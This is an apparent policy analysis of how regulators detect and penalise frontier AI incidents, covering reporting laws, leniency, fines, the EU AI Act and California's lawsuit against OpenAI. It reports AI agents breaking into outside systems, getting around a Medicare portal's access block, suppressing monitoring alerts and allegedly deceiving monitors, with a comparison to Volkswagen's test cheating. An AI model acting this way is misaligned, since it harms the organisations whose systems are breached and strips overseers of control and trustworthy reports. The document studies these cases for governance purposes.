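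It is hard to know how worrying that number is, because the state gives no breakdown. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and an agent that broke into a hospital could each count as a loss of control, and a regulator would need more detail to tell them apart. If none of the incidents injured anyone, SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report most of them, so asking directly seems to have revealed a figure that the reporting law would not have.

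Questioning a company works only if somebody knows enough to ask. California, for example, began asking after a public scandal. The company also prepares the answer, and an authority that finds it inadequate may have to spend months in court to get a better one. The European Commission, which has opened inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, has an advantage because the AI Act lets it seek access to a model and evaluate it directly.

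### The Medicare portal

Victims are in theory well placed to notice an intrusion. Hugging Face noticed one, but the Australian government did not.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching public spending on medicine. When a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, refused some of its requests, the agent got around the block and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as calling the impact "relatively minor".

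The delay in disclosure caused more anger than the intrusion. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. The agent gained access early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a review of old test and training runs prompted by Hugging Face. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed a public address for cybersecurity tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff read the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox, and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear until nine days after the email, and the public heard on 24 September.

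Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he also said the investigation would cover why the government's own systems had missed the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to finish investigating and send a detailed account. The company conceded that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

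If the American reporting deadlines had applied from 12 August, California's 15 days would have ended on 27 August, two weeks before the email, and New York's 72 hours on 15 August. Neither deadline would have shortened the eight weeks in which OpenAI did not notice what its agent had done. The reporting duty probably would not have covered the incident anyway, since nobody was hurt, and the report would have gone to an American state, not to Australia.

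Without Hugging Face, OpenAI might never have carried out the review. One victim with good detection tools exposed an intrusion at another that had none, but it is hard to build a policy on that kind of luck. NPR reports that outside researchers and OpenAI have found further cases of agents using websites and communicating with one another in ways OpenAI did not intend. However, outside researchers can only find traces that agents leave in public places.

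### Why punishment can silence reports

Most of these channels depend on someone inside the company being willing to share bad news, and the threat of a penalty makes that person less willing.

Managers at Northlight, the invented firm from the discussion of deterrence, discover that a team skipped the required tests. The fine is still $100 million and the chance of discovery is still one in ten, so silence costs Northlight $10 million on average, while a report costs it $100 million for certain. Northlight therefore keeps quiet. If the authority instead charges just under $10 million to companies that come forward, Northlight reports. Its expected penalty has barely changed, so it has about as much reason as before to prevent the violation, but the authority now knows about the missing tests and can order the company to run them. The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out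 the general version of this argument in 1994.

The discount has to be large when the authority is unlikely to discover the violation on its own. If Northlight's chance of discovery were 1%, it would report itself only if the reduced fine were below $1 million, and a fine that small would deter almost no violations. A separate penalty for concealment helps, but only if concealment sometimes comes to light, so leniency works best alongside inspections.

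Aviation has tried a version of this for fifty years. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

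The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme in 1975 to collect reports of such near misses. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so since 1976 the reports have gone to NASA, which cannot penalise pilots. NASA removes the names and shares what it learns. The FAA may not use the reports in enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes.

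A pilot who reports also gets limited immunity. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still put a finding on the pilot's record, but it will not impose a fine or a suspension if the pilot:

- sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of becoming aware of it;
- broke the rule inadvertently;
- was not involved in an accident or a crime, and did not show a lack of competence;
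- has had no FAA finding of a violation in the previous five years.

These conditions deny immunity to reckless pilots, and the finding means that a second mistake can be penalised more heavily than the first. The FAA has a comparable programme for airlines and other companies, which can usually avoid a civil penalty if they disclose an inadvertent violation before the agency learns of it, stop it immediately and fix the cause.

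By contrast, the American AI laws mainly require reports after serious harm and leave out most near misses, even though near misses offer the most to learn with the least harm. In Illinois, incident reports go straight to the Attorney General, the state's chief legal officer. Neither its reporting section nor California's offers leniency to developers who come forward. Other companies will also have noticed that OpenAI's admission of more than 80 incidents ended up in a lawsuit against it.

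Copying the aviation system unchanged would be a mistake. Removing a pilot's name from a report hides who the pilot is because there are hundreds of thousands of them, but there are only a handful of frontier developers, so a description of an escaped agent could identify the company. Pilots also have a reason to be careful that a company's managers lack, because a near miss puts their own lives at risk. And aviation's immunity covers only honest mistakes, so it would not have protected OpenAI if, as California alleges, the company "knowingly" developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards. Still, a confidential channel for reporting near misses, run by a body that cannot impose fines, would add something that none of the three state laws provides.

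### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Leniency will not persuade a company to report itself if it is cheating on purpose and expects not to be caught. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years before outside researchers caught it by measuring the cars' emissions themselves.

American regulators tested car emissions in a laboratory, running each car on rollers at speeds that followed a published pattern. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that could recognise the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and how long the engine had run. The software ran the emission controls fully during the test but turned them down on the road, where the cars produced up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs.

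In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The council expected the cars to be clean and hoped to use them as an example for Europe. The team put portable equipment in a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW. The BMW mostly stayed within the emissions limit. The Jetta exceeded it by 15 to 35 times and the Passat by 5 to 20 times, although both Volkswagens had passed laboratory tests.

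The university published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's air regulator tested them again and found that the emissions were still too high. Volkswagen did not admit the deception until September 2015, when regulators threatened its sales by refusing to approve its diesel models for the following year.

An AI model could also behave well in a test and badly elsewhere. California alleges that OpenAI's models conceal misbehaviour and try to deceive the systems that monitor them. It also cites OpenAI's own October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, so some people knew and could have told a regulator. But a model might learn to behave differently in tests without anyone at the company intending or knowing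 it, and then whistleblower protections and reporting requirements would not bring the behaviour to light.

The West Virginia team also didn't need permission to drive an ordinary car on a public road. Researchers can similarly probe a released AI model by using it as a customer would. They can't do that with unreleased models that developers run internally, like the agent that got into the Medicare portal.

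## Fines and civil penalties

Fines are the most common penalty in AI laws, and the amounts vary widely. A large frontier developer that fails to report a serious incident to California risks a $1 million fine, while a comparable failure in the EU could cost it 3% of its worldwide revenue.

### Fines already in law

| Law | Maximum | Who imposes it | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101: providers of general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |
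| EU AI Act, Article 99: prohibited practices | 7% of worldwide annual turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | National authorities or courts | 2 August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | A court, if the Attorney General sues | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | A court, if the Attorney General sues | 1 January 2027 |
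| Illinois, SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | A court, if the Attorney General sues | 1 January 2027 |

Article 99 sets fines for uses of AI that the EU has banned, such as certain kinds of social scoring. Article 101 matters more to frontier developers, because it lets the EU fine them for failing to assess and reduce systemic risk.

The American laws penalise a narrower set of failures. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer can owe a penalty if it withholds a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own safety framework. The penalty section of New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Violations* (2026), lists almost the same failures, and the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* adds failing to have an audit. None of the three laws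 penalises a developer simply for building a dangerous model.

The penalty sections also don't explain how to count violations. In California, a company that hides ten incidents can presumably owe $10 million, but if it ignores one promise in its framework for a year, that might count as one violation or hundreds. California requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents too, but its penalty section covers only developers with revenue above $500 million.

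Illinois also has one small daily fine. After a hearing, its emergency management agency can charge a developer $1,000 a day for failing to file a yearly statement of its owners and contacts or to correct false information in the statement.

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the law's framework and audit duties begin only in 2028, so the Attorney General will have fewer failures to penalise in its first year. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's law in December 2025 and its final, amended version in March 2026 (Mondaq, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, 2026). California's law is already in force, but the state sued OpenAI under older laws, seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation.

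New York has divided the work between two bodies. The RAISE Act created an office in the Department of Financial Services, now called the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). It writes rules, publishes an annual report and charges developers fees to fund itself, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. The Attorney General brings the lawsuits, and her AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which she announced on 17 November 2026, will lead that work. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) adds that the unit will lend technical expertise to investigations elsewhere in her office. That expertise may matter as much as the size of the fine, since a prosecutor who can't read an agent's logs will struggle to prove what happened.

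Lawmakers in New York and California started with much higher fines. New York's original Act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The governor had pressed for lower penalties, and the New York Law Journal (2025) called the resulting stakes "modest". The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 records a cut from $10 million to $1 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have capped fines at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the caps would have been $100 million and $300 million.

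### Proposals to charge by the day

The current American proposals raise the stakes mainly by charging for each day that a violation lasts.

| Bill | Proposed penalty | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act 2.0 (New York) | Up to $1 million a day for a first violation, $3 million a day for later ones | Introduced in October 2026 |
| Schatz–Warner bill (US Senate) | $250,000 per violation per day | Not enacted |
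| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (US Senate) | At least $1 million a day | Introduced in September 2025, not enacted |

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would require developers of advanced AI to take part in a federal evaluation programme before they deploy a system. Unusually, it sets a minimum fine for those who don't, so a court could not reduce the penalty to a token sum.

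State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced RAISE Act 2.0 after the summer's incidents. PYMNTS calculates that a repeat violation lasting 30 days would cost up to $90 million in penalties. The bill would also cover any frontier developer that has spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, whatever its revenue. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) explains that this provision is meant to cover well-funded companies that have not yet released a product. Because these companies have no revenue, they fall below the $500 million threshold in the existing laws.

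In early November the bill was in the Senate's Rules Committee, according to BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI*. New York's two-year legislative session ends at the end of 2026 and the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any of the three bills that doesn't pass within weeks.

### One violation under each kind of fine

Suppose Northlight, the invented developer from the discussion of deterrence, has annual revenue of $10 billion. As before, it gains $40 million by skipping three months of safety tests and has a one in ten chance of having to pay a penalty. Assume that each law treats the missing tests as one violation lasting 90 days, and that any penalty the authority obtains is the maximum allowed.

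- A fixed cap of $1 million gives an expected penalty of 10% × $1 million = $100,000.
- A fine of $1 million a day comes to 90 × $1 million = $90 million, and 10% of that is $9 million.
- A fine of 3% of turnover comes to 3% × $10 billion = $300 million, and 10% of that is $30 million.

All three are less than $40 million, so Northlight skips the tests in each case. The last column of the table below shows how likely a penalty would have to be for Northlight to run them.

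| Form of fine | Penalty for 90 days | Expected penalty at 10% | Chance needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million cap | $1 million | $100,000 | None is high enough |
| $250,000 a day | $22.5 million | $2.25 million | None is high enough |
| $1 million a day | $90 million | $9 million | 44% |
| $3 million a day (repeat violation) | $270 million | $27 million | 15% |
| 3% of turnover | $300 million | $30 million | 13% |

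The fixed cap would not deter Northlight, which would still gain $39 million if the state caught every violation. The turnover-based fine is almost large enough to deter it, and would be sufficient if detection improved modestly.

The effect of these penalties depends heavily on a company's size. For a firm with revenue of $100 million, the $1 million cap would cost 1% of a year's revenue, which hurts, but 90 days at $1 million a day would almost certainly bankrupt it. The firm could bear a 3% fine, which would be $3 million, but Article 101 allows up to €15 million if that is higher, as it is here. Article 99 protects small and medium-sized firms by applying the lower of its two limits to them, but Article 101, as the EU adopted it in 2024, has no such rule.

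At the other extreme, a group with annual revenue of $400 billion, roughly the size of Google's parent Alphabet, takes in $1 million in less than two minutes and $90 million in about two hours. Only a fine set as a share of turnover, which could reach $12 billion, is large enough to matter to it. A fine that size would be far too large for a violation worth $40 million, but the Commission has to keep its fines proportionate.

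Turnover also understates the resources of a company that is growing fast or has nothing to sell yet. Article 101 uses the previous financial year, so if Northlight's revenue tripled in a year, a 3% fine would equal only 1% of its current revenue. A laboratory with billions from investors and no customers could be fined at most €15 million.

Daily fines give a company a reason to stop a violation quickly. They are less effective against brief events, such as a false statement or an AI agent's break-in, unless the authority can point to a failure that lasted longer. They can also discourage people from admitting a hidden violation, because the possible fine grows every day. At $1 million a day, a manager who discovers on day 200 that the company never ran its tests would be admitting to a violation with a possible fine of $200 million.

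California sets the same maximum penalty for every violation, including repeat violations. New York and Illinois triple the maximum for subsequent violations, but their penalty sections don't specify whether a court must have ruled on the first violation before the next one counts as "subsequent". If a ruling is required, a company could break the law several times while its first case was still in court and face only the lower maximum each time.

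### From information request to fine in the EU

The European Commission does not need to sue anyone to impose a fine under Article 101. It investigates through its AI Office and then decides the case itself, in roughly these steps:

1. The Commission asks the company for documents or information. It may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first.
2. If the answers are not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can demand access to the model, including its source code.
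3. It opens formal proceedings, which signal that it is pursuing a suspected violation but do not establish one.
4. It sends the company its preliminary findings and gives it an opportunity to respond.
5. It decides whether the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and sets a fine that reflects the nature, gravity and duration of the violation.
6. The company can go to the Court of Justice of the EU, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

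The Commission only has to show negligence, so it need not prove that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. Having to prove that would be a serious obstacle under computer-crime law. A company also risks the full 3% fine if it ignores an information request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model. Northlight could owe up to $300 million for such obstruction alone. California, by contrast, has had to complain in court about the quality of OpenAI's answers.

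The Commission can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, and a company that disobeys risks the same fine.

### The first inquiries

The AI Office sent its first formal information requests to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

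In October, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, met the Commission's panel of scientific experts on 9 October and later confirmed an investigation of both companies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that the questions covered safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The Commission also wants to know how many incidents there were, whether they affected European companies, and how OpenAI and Anthropic have changed their risk assessments since. It sent each of the two developers two requests and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

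On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The "investigation" that Virkkunen confirmed was therefore still at the first step of the procedure, and the Commission had fined no one over the incidents.

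### Whether the Act reaches models in testing

A fine would depend on whether the exemption for research and testing in Article 2(8) covers the tests from which the agents escaped. Some legal experts believe it does. A Commission official told the press that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico calls the Commission's interpretation broad and says it could lead to the first court battles.

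The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this exception probably doesn't help the Commission. The Act defines the phrase as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, in order to gather data. An escape from a laboratory test hardly fits that definition, because nobody at OpenAI meant to test anything on Hugging Face.

A more promising route for the Commission is Article 55, which requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. Bloomberg's sources described a similar theory, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The word "development" in Article 55 would have no effect unless the Act covered some of what happens before release. The companies can answer that the duty falls only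 on "providers", meaning those who place a model on the market, and that an unreleased model has no provider yet. This answer is weaker where a released model took part, as may be true of GPT-5.6 Sol in the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI could also argue that the Commission cannot punish it retroactively, because the attack took place before the Commission had the power to fine. The Commission could reply that the duties were already binding and that any failure to assess the risk continued into August. It would have a stronger case if it found fault with something that happened after it gained that power, such as the companies' replies to its questions.

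### Eight years of data protection fines

The AI Act's fines resemble those of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. The GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher, and authorities have used it against some of the same technology groups.

The law firm CMS, which keeps a public tracker, had recorded more than 2,200 fines under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by March 2025. Another firm, DLA Piper, put the total value of GDPR fines at about €7.1 billion by January 2026. Ireland's regulator imposed more than half of that amount. Many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

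The percentage in a statute is a poor guide to what a company should expect to pay. Ireland imposed the record fine, €1.2 billion, on Meta in 2023 for transferring Europeans' data to the United States. That was about 1% of Meta's revenue in the previous year. Luxembourg's €746 million fine on Amazon in 2021 was about 0.2% of Amazon's revenue in the previous year. If the Commission fined Northlight at Meta's rate, the penalty would be $100 million instead of $300 million, and with a one in ten chance of a fine, the expected penalty would fall to $10 million.

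The large cases were also slow. Ireland took almost three years to complete its inquiry into Meta's transfers, and more than three and a half to fine TikTok €530 million in 2025. The first court to hear Amazon's challenge upheld the fine in March 2025, nearly four years after it was imposed.

Collecting the fines has gone worst of all. According to Irish press reports at the start of 2026, the country's regulator had collected about €20 million of the more than €4 billion it had imposed, or about half of one per cent. The main reason is that a company in Ireland does not have to pay until a court has confirmed the fine, and the companies with the biggest fines have appealed. Many may still have to pay, but they have the use of the money until then.

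The AI Act may do better on this point, because the Commission imposes fines on model providers itself. Under the EU's treaties, an appeal against a Commission decision does not automatically suspend it. In competition cases, the Commission usually requires a company that appeals to pay the fine provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The Act also doesn't depend on one small country to enforce the rules against most of the large companies, although the Commission's AI Office will have to oversee every provider of general-purpose models.

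It is harder to tell whether the GDPR's fines changed conduct. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 leading websites and the outside technology companies whose tools they used, many of which collected visitors' data. In the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, websites' use of these companies fell by 15% for visitors from the EU. No authority had yet imposed a large GDPR fine, so the threat of fines, or simply the new law, must have caused the drop. By the end of 2018 the overall effect had disappeared, lasting only in advertising, the category that regulators examined most closely. This fits the wider evidence that scrutiny deters companies for longer than a high maximum fine does.

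### The case against high fines

Opponents of tough AI laws often warn that they will hurt small companies. Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to Raise the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) argued that the original RAISE bill's record-keeping duties might push start-ups and research organisations out of the market. Companies bear this compliance cost even if they never break the rules, and a revenue threshold addresses most of the concern. But the GDPR study gives it some support. Websites that cut back on outside companies were more likely to keep the biggest ones, including those owned by Google and Facebook, and concentration rose by 17%, though this effect also faded.

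A better objection to higher fines applies only to the American laws, which penalise a developer for breaking a safety framework that it wrote itself. Higher fines give the developer's lawyers a reason to remove every specific promise. Northlight, for example, could avoid most of this risk by replacing "three months of testing by an outside team" with "appropriate testing" in its framework. The incentive to do so is weak when fines are capped at $1 million, but would be strong if they could reach $300 million. The remedy is to put the important duties into the law before raising the fines. The EU has partly done this by requiring providers to assess and mitigate systemic risk whatever their own documents promise. RAISE Act 2.0 would add a similar duty by requiring risk assessments every 90 days.

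High fines can also discourage companies from reporting their own violations. Discounts for self-reporting would counter this, but they only work if the fine is high to begin with, and a state that can seek at most $1 million can offer only a small discount.

Some companies may keep their products out of the EU. In 2024 Meta withheld a version of its Llama model there and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation. The law is working if a company withholds a model because it cannot show that the model is safe. But if the reason is that nobody can tell what the law requires, Europeans lose a useful product with no gain in safety. The dispute over testing shows how unclear the AI Act still is. Clarifying the duty would be a better response than reducing the fines, because it is unfair to fine a company any amount for breaking a rule it cannot understand.

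Governments may also hesitate to impose large fines on another country's leading companies. President Trump has already accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. The Commission could avoid that quarrel by setting fines far below 3%, but companies would then expect smaller penalties in the future.

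## Orders to change, suspend or withdraw an AI system

A company that pays a fine keeps the model it built by breaking the rule, along with any lead over its rivals. An order to stop can take both away. Suppose a regulator pulls Northlight's models from the market for 30 days. With revenue of $10 billion a year, the company would lose about $820 million in sales. If it sees a one in ten chance of such an order, its expected loss is $82 million, about twice the $40 million it gains by skipping the tests. At the same odds, the expected loss from the EU's maximum fine is $30 million.

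A mistaken order also does more damage than a mistaken fine. A court can refund a fine but can't restore a month of lost business, and the order also harms customers who depend on the model. Much of the law in this area therefore deals with who may stop an activity and how much proof they need.

Orders of this kind take several forms:

- A court can grant an injunction, which may forbid a practice or require a safeguard.
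- It can order a company to abate a public nuisance, meaning to remove a condition that harms or endangers the community. The company may have to pay for the clean-up.
- It can order disgorgement, which makes the company give up the profits of its wrongdoing. This is still money, but the gain determines the amount.
- A regulator can restrict the sale of a product or order a recall. This is feasible for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but not for one that people have already downloaded.
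- Where an activity needs a licence, the authority can refuse, suspend or withdraw it.
- An authority can limit the computing power a developer may use, which slows its work without banning it.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California is asking for the first three. On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 others whom the state may name later.

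The California Attorney General calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". He alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and ignored its own internal policies. He also says that a swarm of agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI in another incident. OpenAI has called the Hugging Face breach "unprecedented", but that will be a weak defence if, as the state says, the company has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

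One of the two legal claims rests on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state says OpenAI misled people by promising strict control and constant oversight of its experiments. To prove deception, it has to show that the statements were likely to mislead the public, but not that any customer relied on them or lost money. The claim also covers the agents' unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. A weakness of the deception theory is that OpenAI could stop misleading people by promising less, without changing how it tests.

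The public nuisance claim targets the testing more directly. The state has to prove that OpenAI caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with the rights of a community or a considerable number of people. Judges weigh the harm against the social value of the conduct, and IBTimes UK reports that the state considers the potential harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users to outweigh the value of unsafe testing. But the harm so far has affected a limited number of organisations, some in Australia and Germany. The state replies that any system connected to the internet could be next. A judge would have to accept that this risk already interferes with the rights of Californians.

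California courts have extended nuisance law before. In 2017 an appeal court upheld a finding that three companies had created a public nuisance by promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. The case began in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019.

OpenAI has said publicly that the state singled it out and that it has already strengthened its safeguards. This reply could be the start of a legal defence. Courts grant injunctions to prevent future harm, so the company can argue that no harm remains to be prevented. It can also cite its 16 September framework, which promised to lean towards disclosing incidents "even when significance is uncertain". But the monitoring failure that OpenAI reported in October suggests that the new safeguards also had gaps.

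Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter a few days after filing it, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*. No court has ruled on the claims. Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling* reports that OpenAI fought to keep an earlier public nuisance case in Florida away from a state jury, so the California case may also begin with an argument about procedure.

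### What the money could come to

The state wants up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, or up to $5,000 per violation from the two named defendants together. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control that OpenAI admitted | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent in the Hugging Face attack | About 700 | $3.5 million |
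| Each Californian who saw a misleading promise (invented figure) | 1 million | $5 billion |

The first two sums are trivial for OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* cites a report that California attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic.

There is precedent for the third. In a case about misleading marketing of surgical mesh, a California judge fined Johnson & Johnson $1,250 for each communication with doctors and patients. An appeal court reduced the penalty in 2022, but it still came to $302 million. To get a similar sum from OpenAI, however, the state would have to count deceptive statements instead of dangerous tests, so most of the penalty would be for OpenAI's publicity and very little for the break-in itself.

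Disgorgement could yield more, but it is hard to say what OpenAI earned from an unsafe test of an unreleased model. The state might argue that the company saved money on isolation and monitoring or brought later products to market sooner, but estimating either gain would take a lot of guesswork.

An injunction doesn't depend on this counting. A judge could forbid OpenAI from testing its most capable models with their safeguards off until it meets certain conditions, or could appoint an outside monitor. A developer that can't test a model will struggle to finish it. Reuters reports that Bonta wants the court to ensure that OpenAI develops and tests its models safely, but an order simply to "test safely" would be too vague to enforce. The judge would have to specify the precautions, and for that the state needs details of OpenAI's methods, which it says the company is withholding.

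The court could also issue an injunction before trial. When a California public authority sues under a statute that allows injunctions and shows that it will probably win, judges presume that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, as OpenAI would surely try to do.

The order's wording would matter because, in California, an appeal generally suspends an order that requires new action but not one that forbids something. A ban on certain tests could therefore take effect at once, while a command to build better monitoring might not take effect for years. If OpenAI deliberately disobeyed, the Unfair Competition Law would add a penalty of only $6,000 a day. The more serious threat would be contempt of court, for which judges can jail people.

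The state has its own financial reason for restraint. The AI boom has helped turn its budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times, so an order that drove OpenAI's research elsewhere would be expensive.

### The missing statute

The complaint's title page doesn't list SB 53, California's law for frontier developers. The case may still involve SB 53 indirectly, because a business practice can be "unlawful" under the Unfair Competition Law if it breaks another statute.

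States have good reasons to rely on the older laws. SB 53's definition of an incident does not fit the attack well, since no injury has come to light, and Regulatory Oversight (2025) notes that deception by a model counts only outside testing. The law's penalty section also provides only for fines, so a state that wants to change how OpenAI tests has to seek an injunction under another law.

The state could try to add a claim that OpenAI broke its own published safety framework, which would fit SB 53 better. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group, the Midas Project, had already accused the company of violating the law with its release of GPT-5.3-Codex. Bonta's office responded that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws. After the summer attack, state lawmakers told Mission Local that it was "unclear" whether AI companies were complying. State Senator Scott Wiener,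 who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, said the earlier bill would have covered the incident. OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047 but now want SB 53 strengthened.

### When private groups ask for a halt

Four days before California sued, the advocacy group Irreplaceable Education Fund and three others sued in the same court with a broader demand. LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports that the groups want to halt further development. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and relies heavily on their executives' warnings, including Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI will go "really, really badly".

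Private plaintiffs, unlike the Attorney General, can sue only if they have lost money or property of their own. The California Supreme Court eased this requirement in 2023 by ruling that an organisation can qualify if it diverts resources to fight a practice that threatens its mission. Federal courts have their own requirement, called standing, that a plaintiff have a sufficient personal stake to sue. Midpage's *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025) summarises a case in which a Hawaii resident tried to keep OpenAI's products out of the state until the company added safety measures. The judge found that he lacked standing but let him revise most of his claims.

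Even with standing, the groups would face the harder problem of persuading a judge to decide whether five companies should stop developing AI. A judge can assess whether one company isolated its tests properly, but this decision is closer to making national policy, and most judges will want to leave it to a legislature.

### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has made companies destroy algorithms. The agency enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, and in September 2026 one of its officials confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI developers. The inquiry may not lead to an order, but the FTC's past cases show what an order could require.

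In 2019 the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data, to delete the data and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 Everalbum, a photo storage company, agreed to delete facial recognition models it had trained on customers' photos without proper consent. The owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app, agreed in 2022 to delete models built on data it had collected unlawfully from children, and also paid $1.5 million.

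Deletion removes the gain from the violation, however rich the company is. In these cases, though, the violation was in how the company got its data, and the model was a direct product of it. A model that escaped from a badly isolated test is dangerous for a different reason, and its training data may be lawful. A court might well think it excessive to destroy a model that cost a billion dollars when better isolation would solve the problem. Everalbum and Kurbo's owner also settled, so their cases are little evidence of how such an order would fare against a developer determined to fight it.

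Deleting a model might not work as a safety measure, because the developer's staff would still know how to build it and other models trained on its output could keep some of its abilities.

### Who may stop a model

A law can give a regulator the power to stop a model or reserve that power for a judge. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission act without a judge. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which the company has shared privately with members of Congress, would require a judge's order. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Department of Commerce could ask for an order, and no other federal agency could suspend a model.

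| | EU AI Act | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | A federal judge in Washington, D.C. |
| On what evidence | The restriction must be "necessary and appropriate" | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
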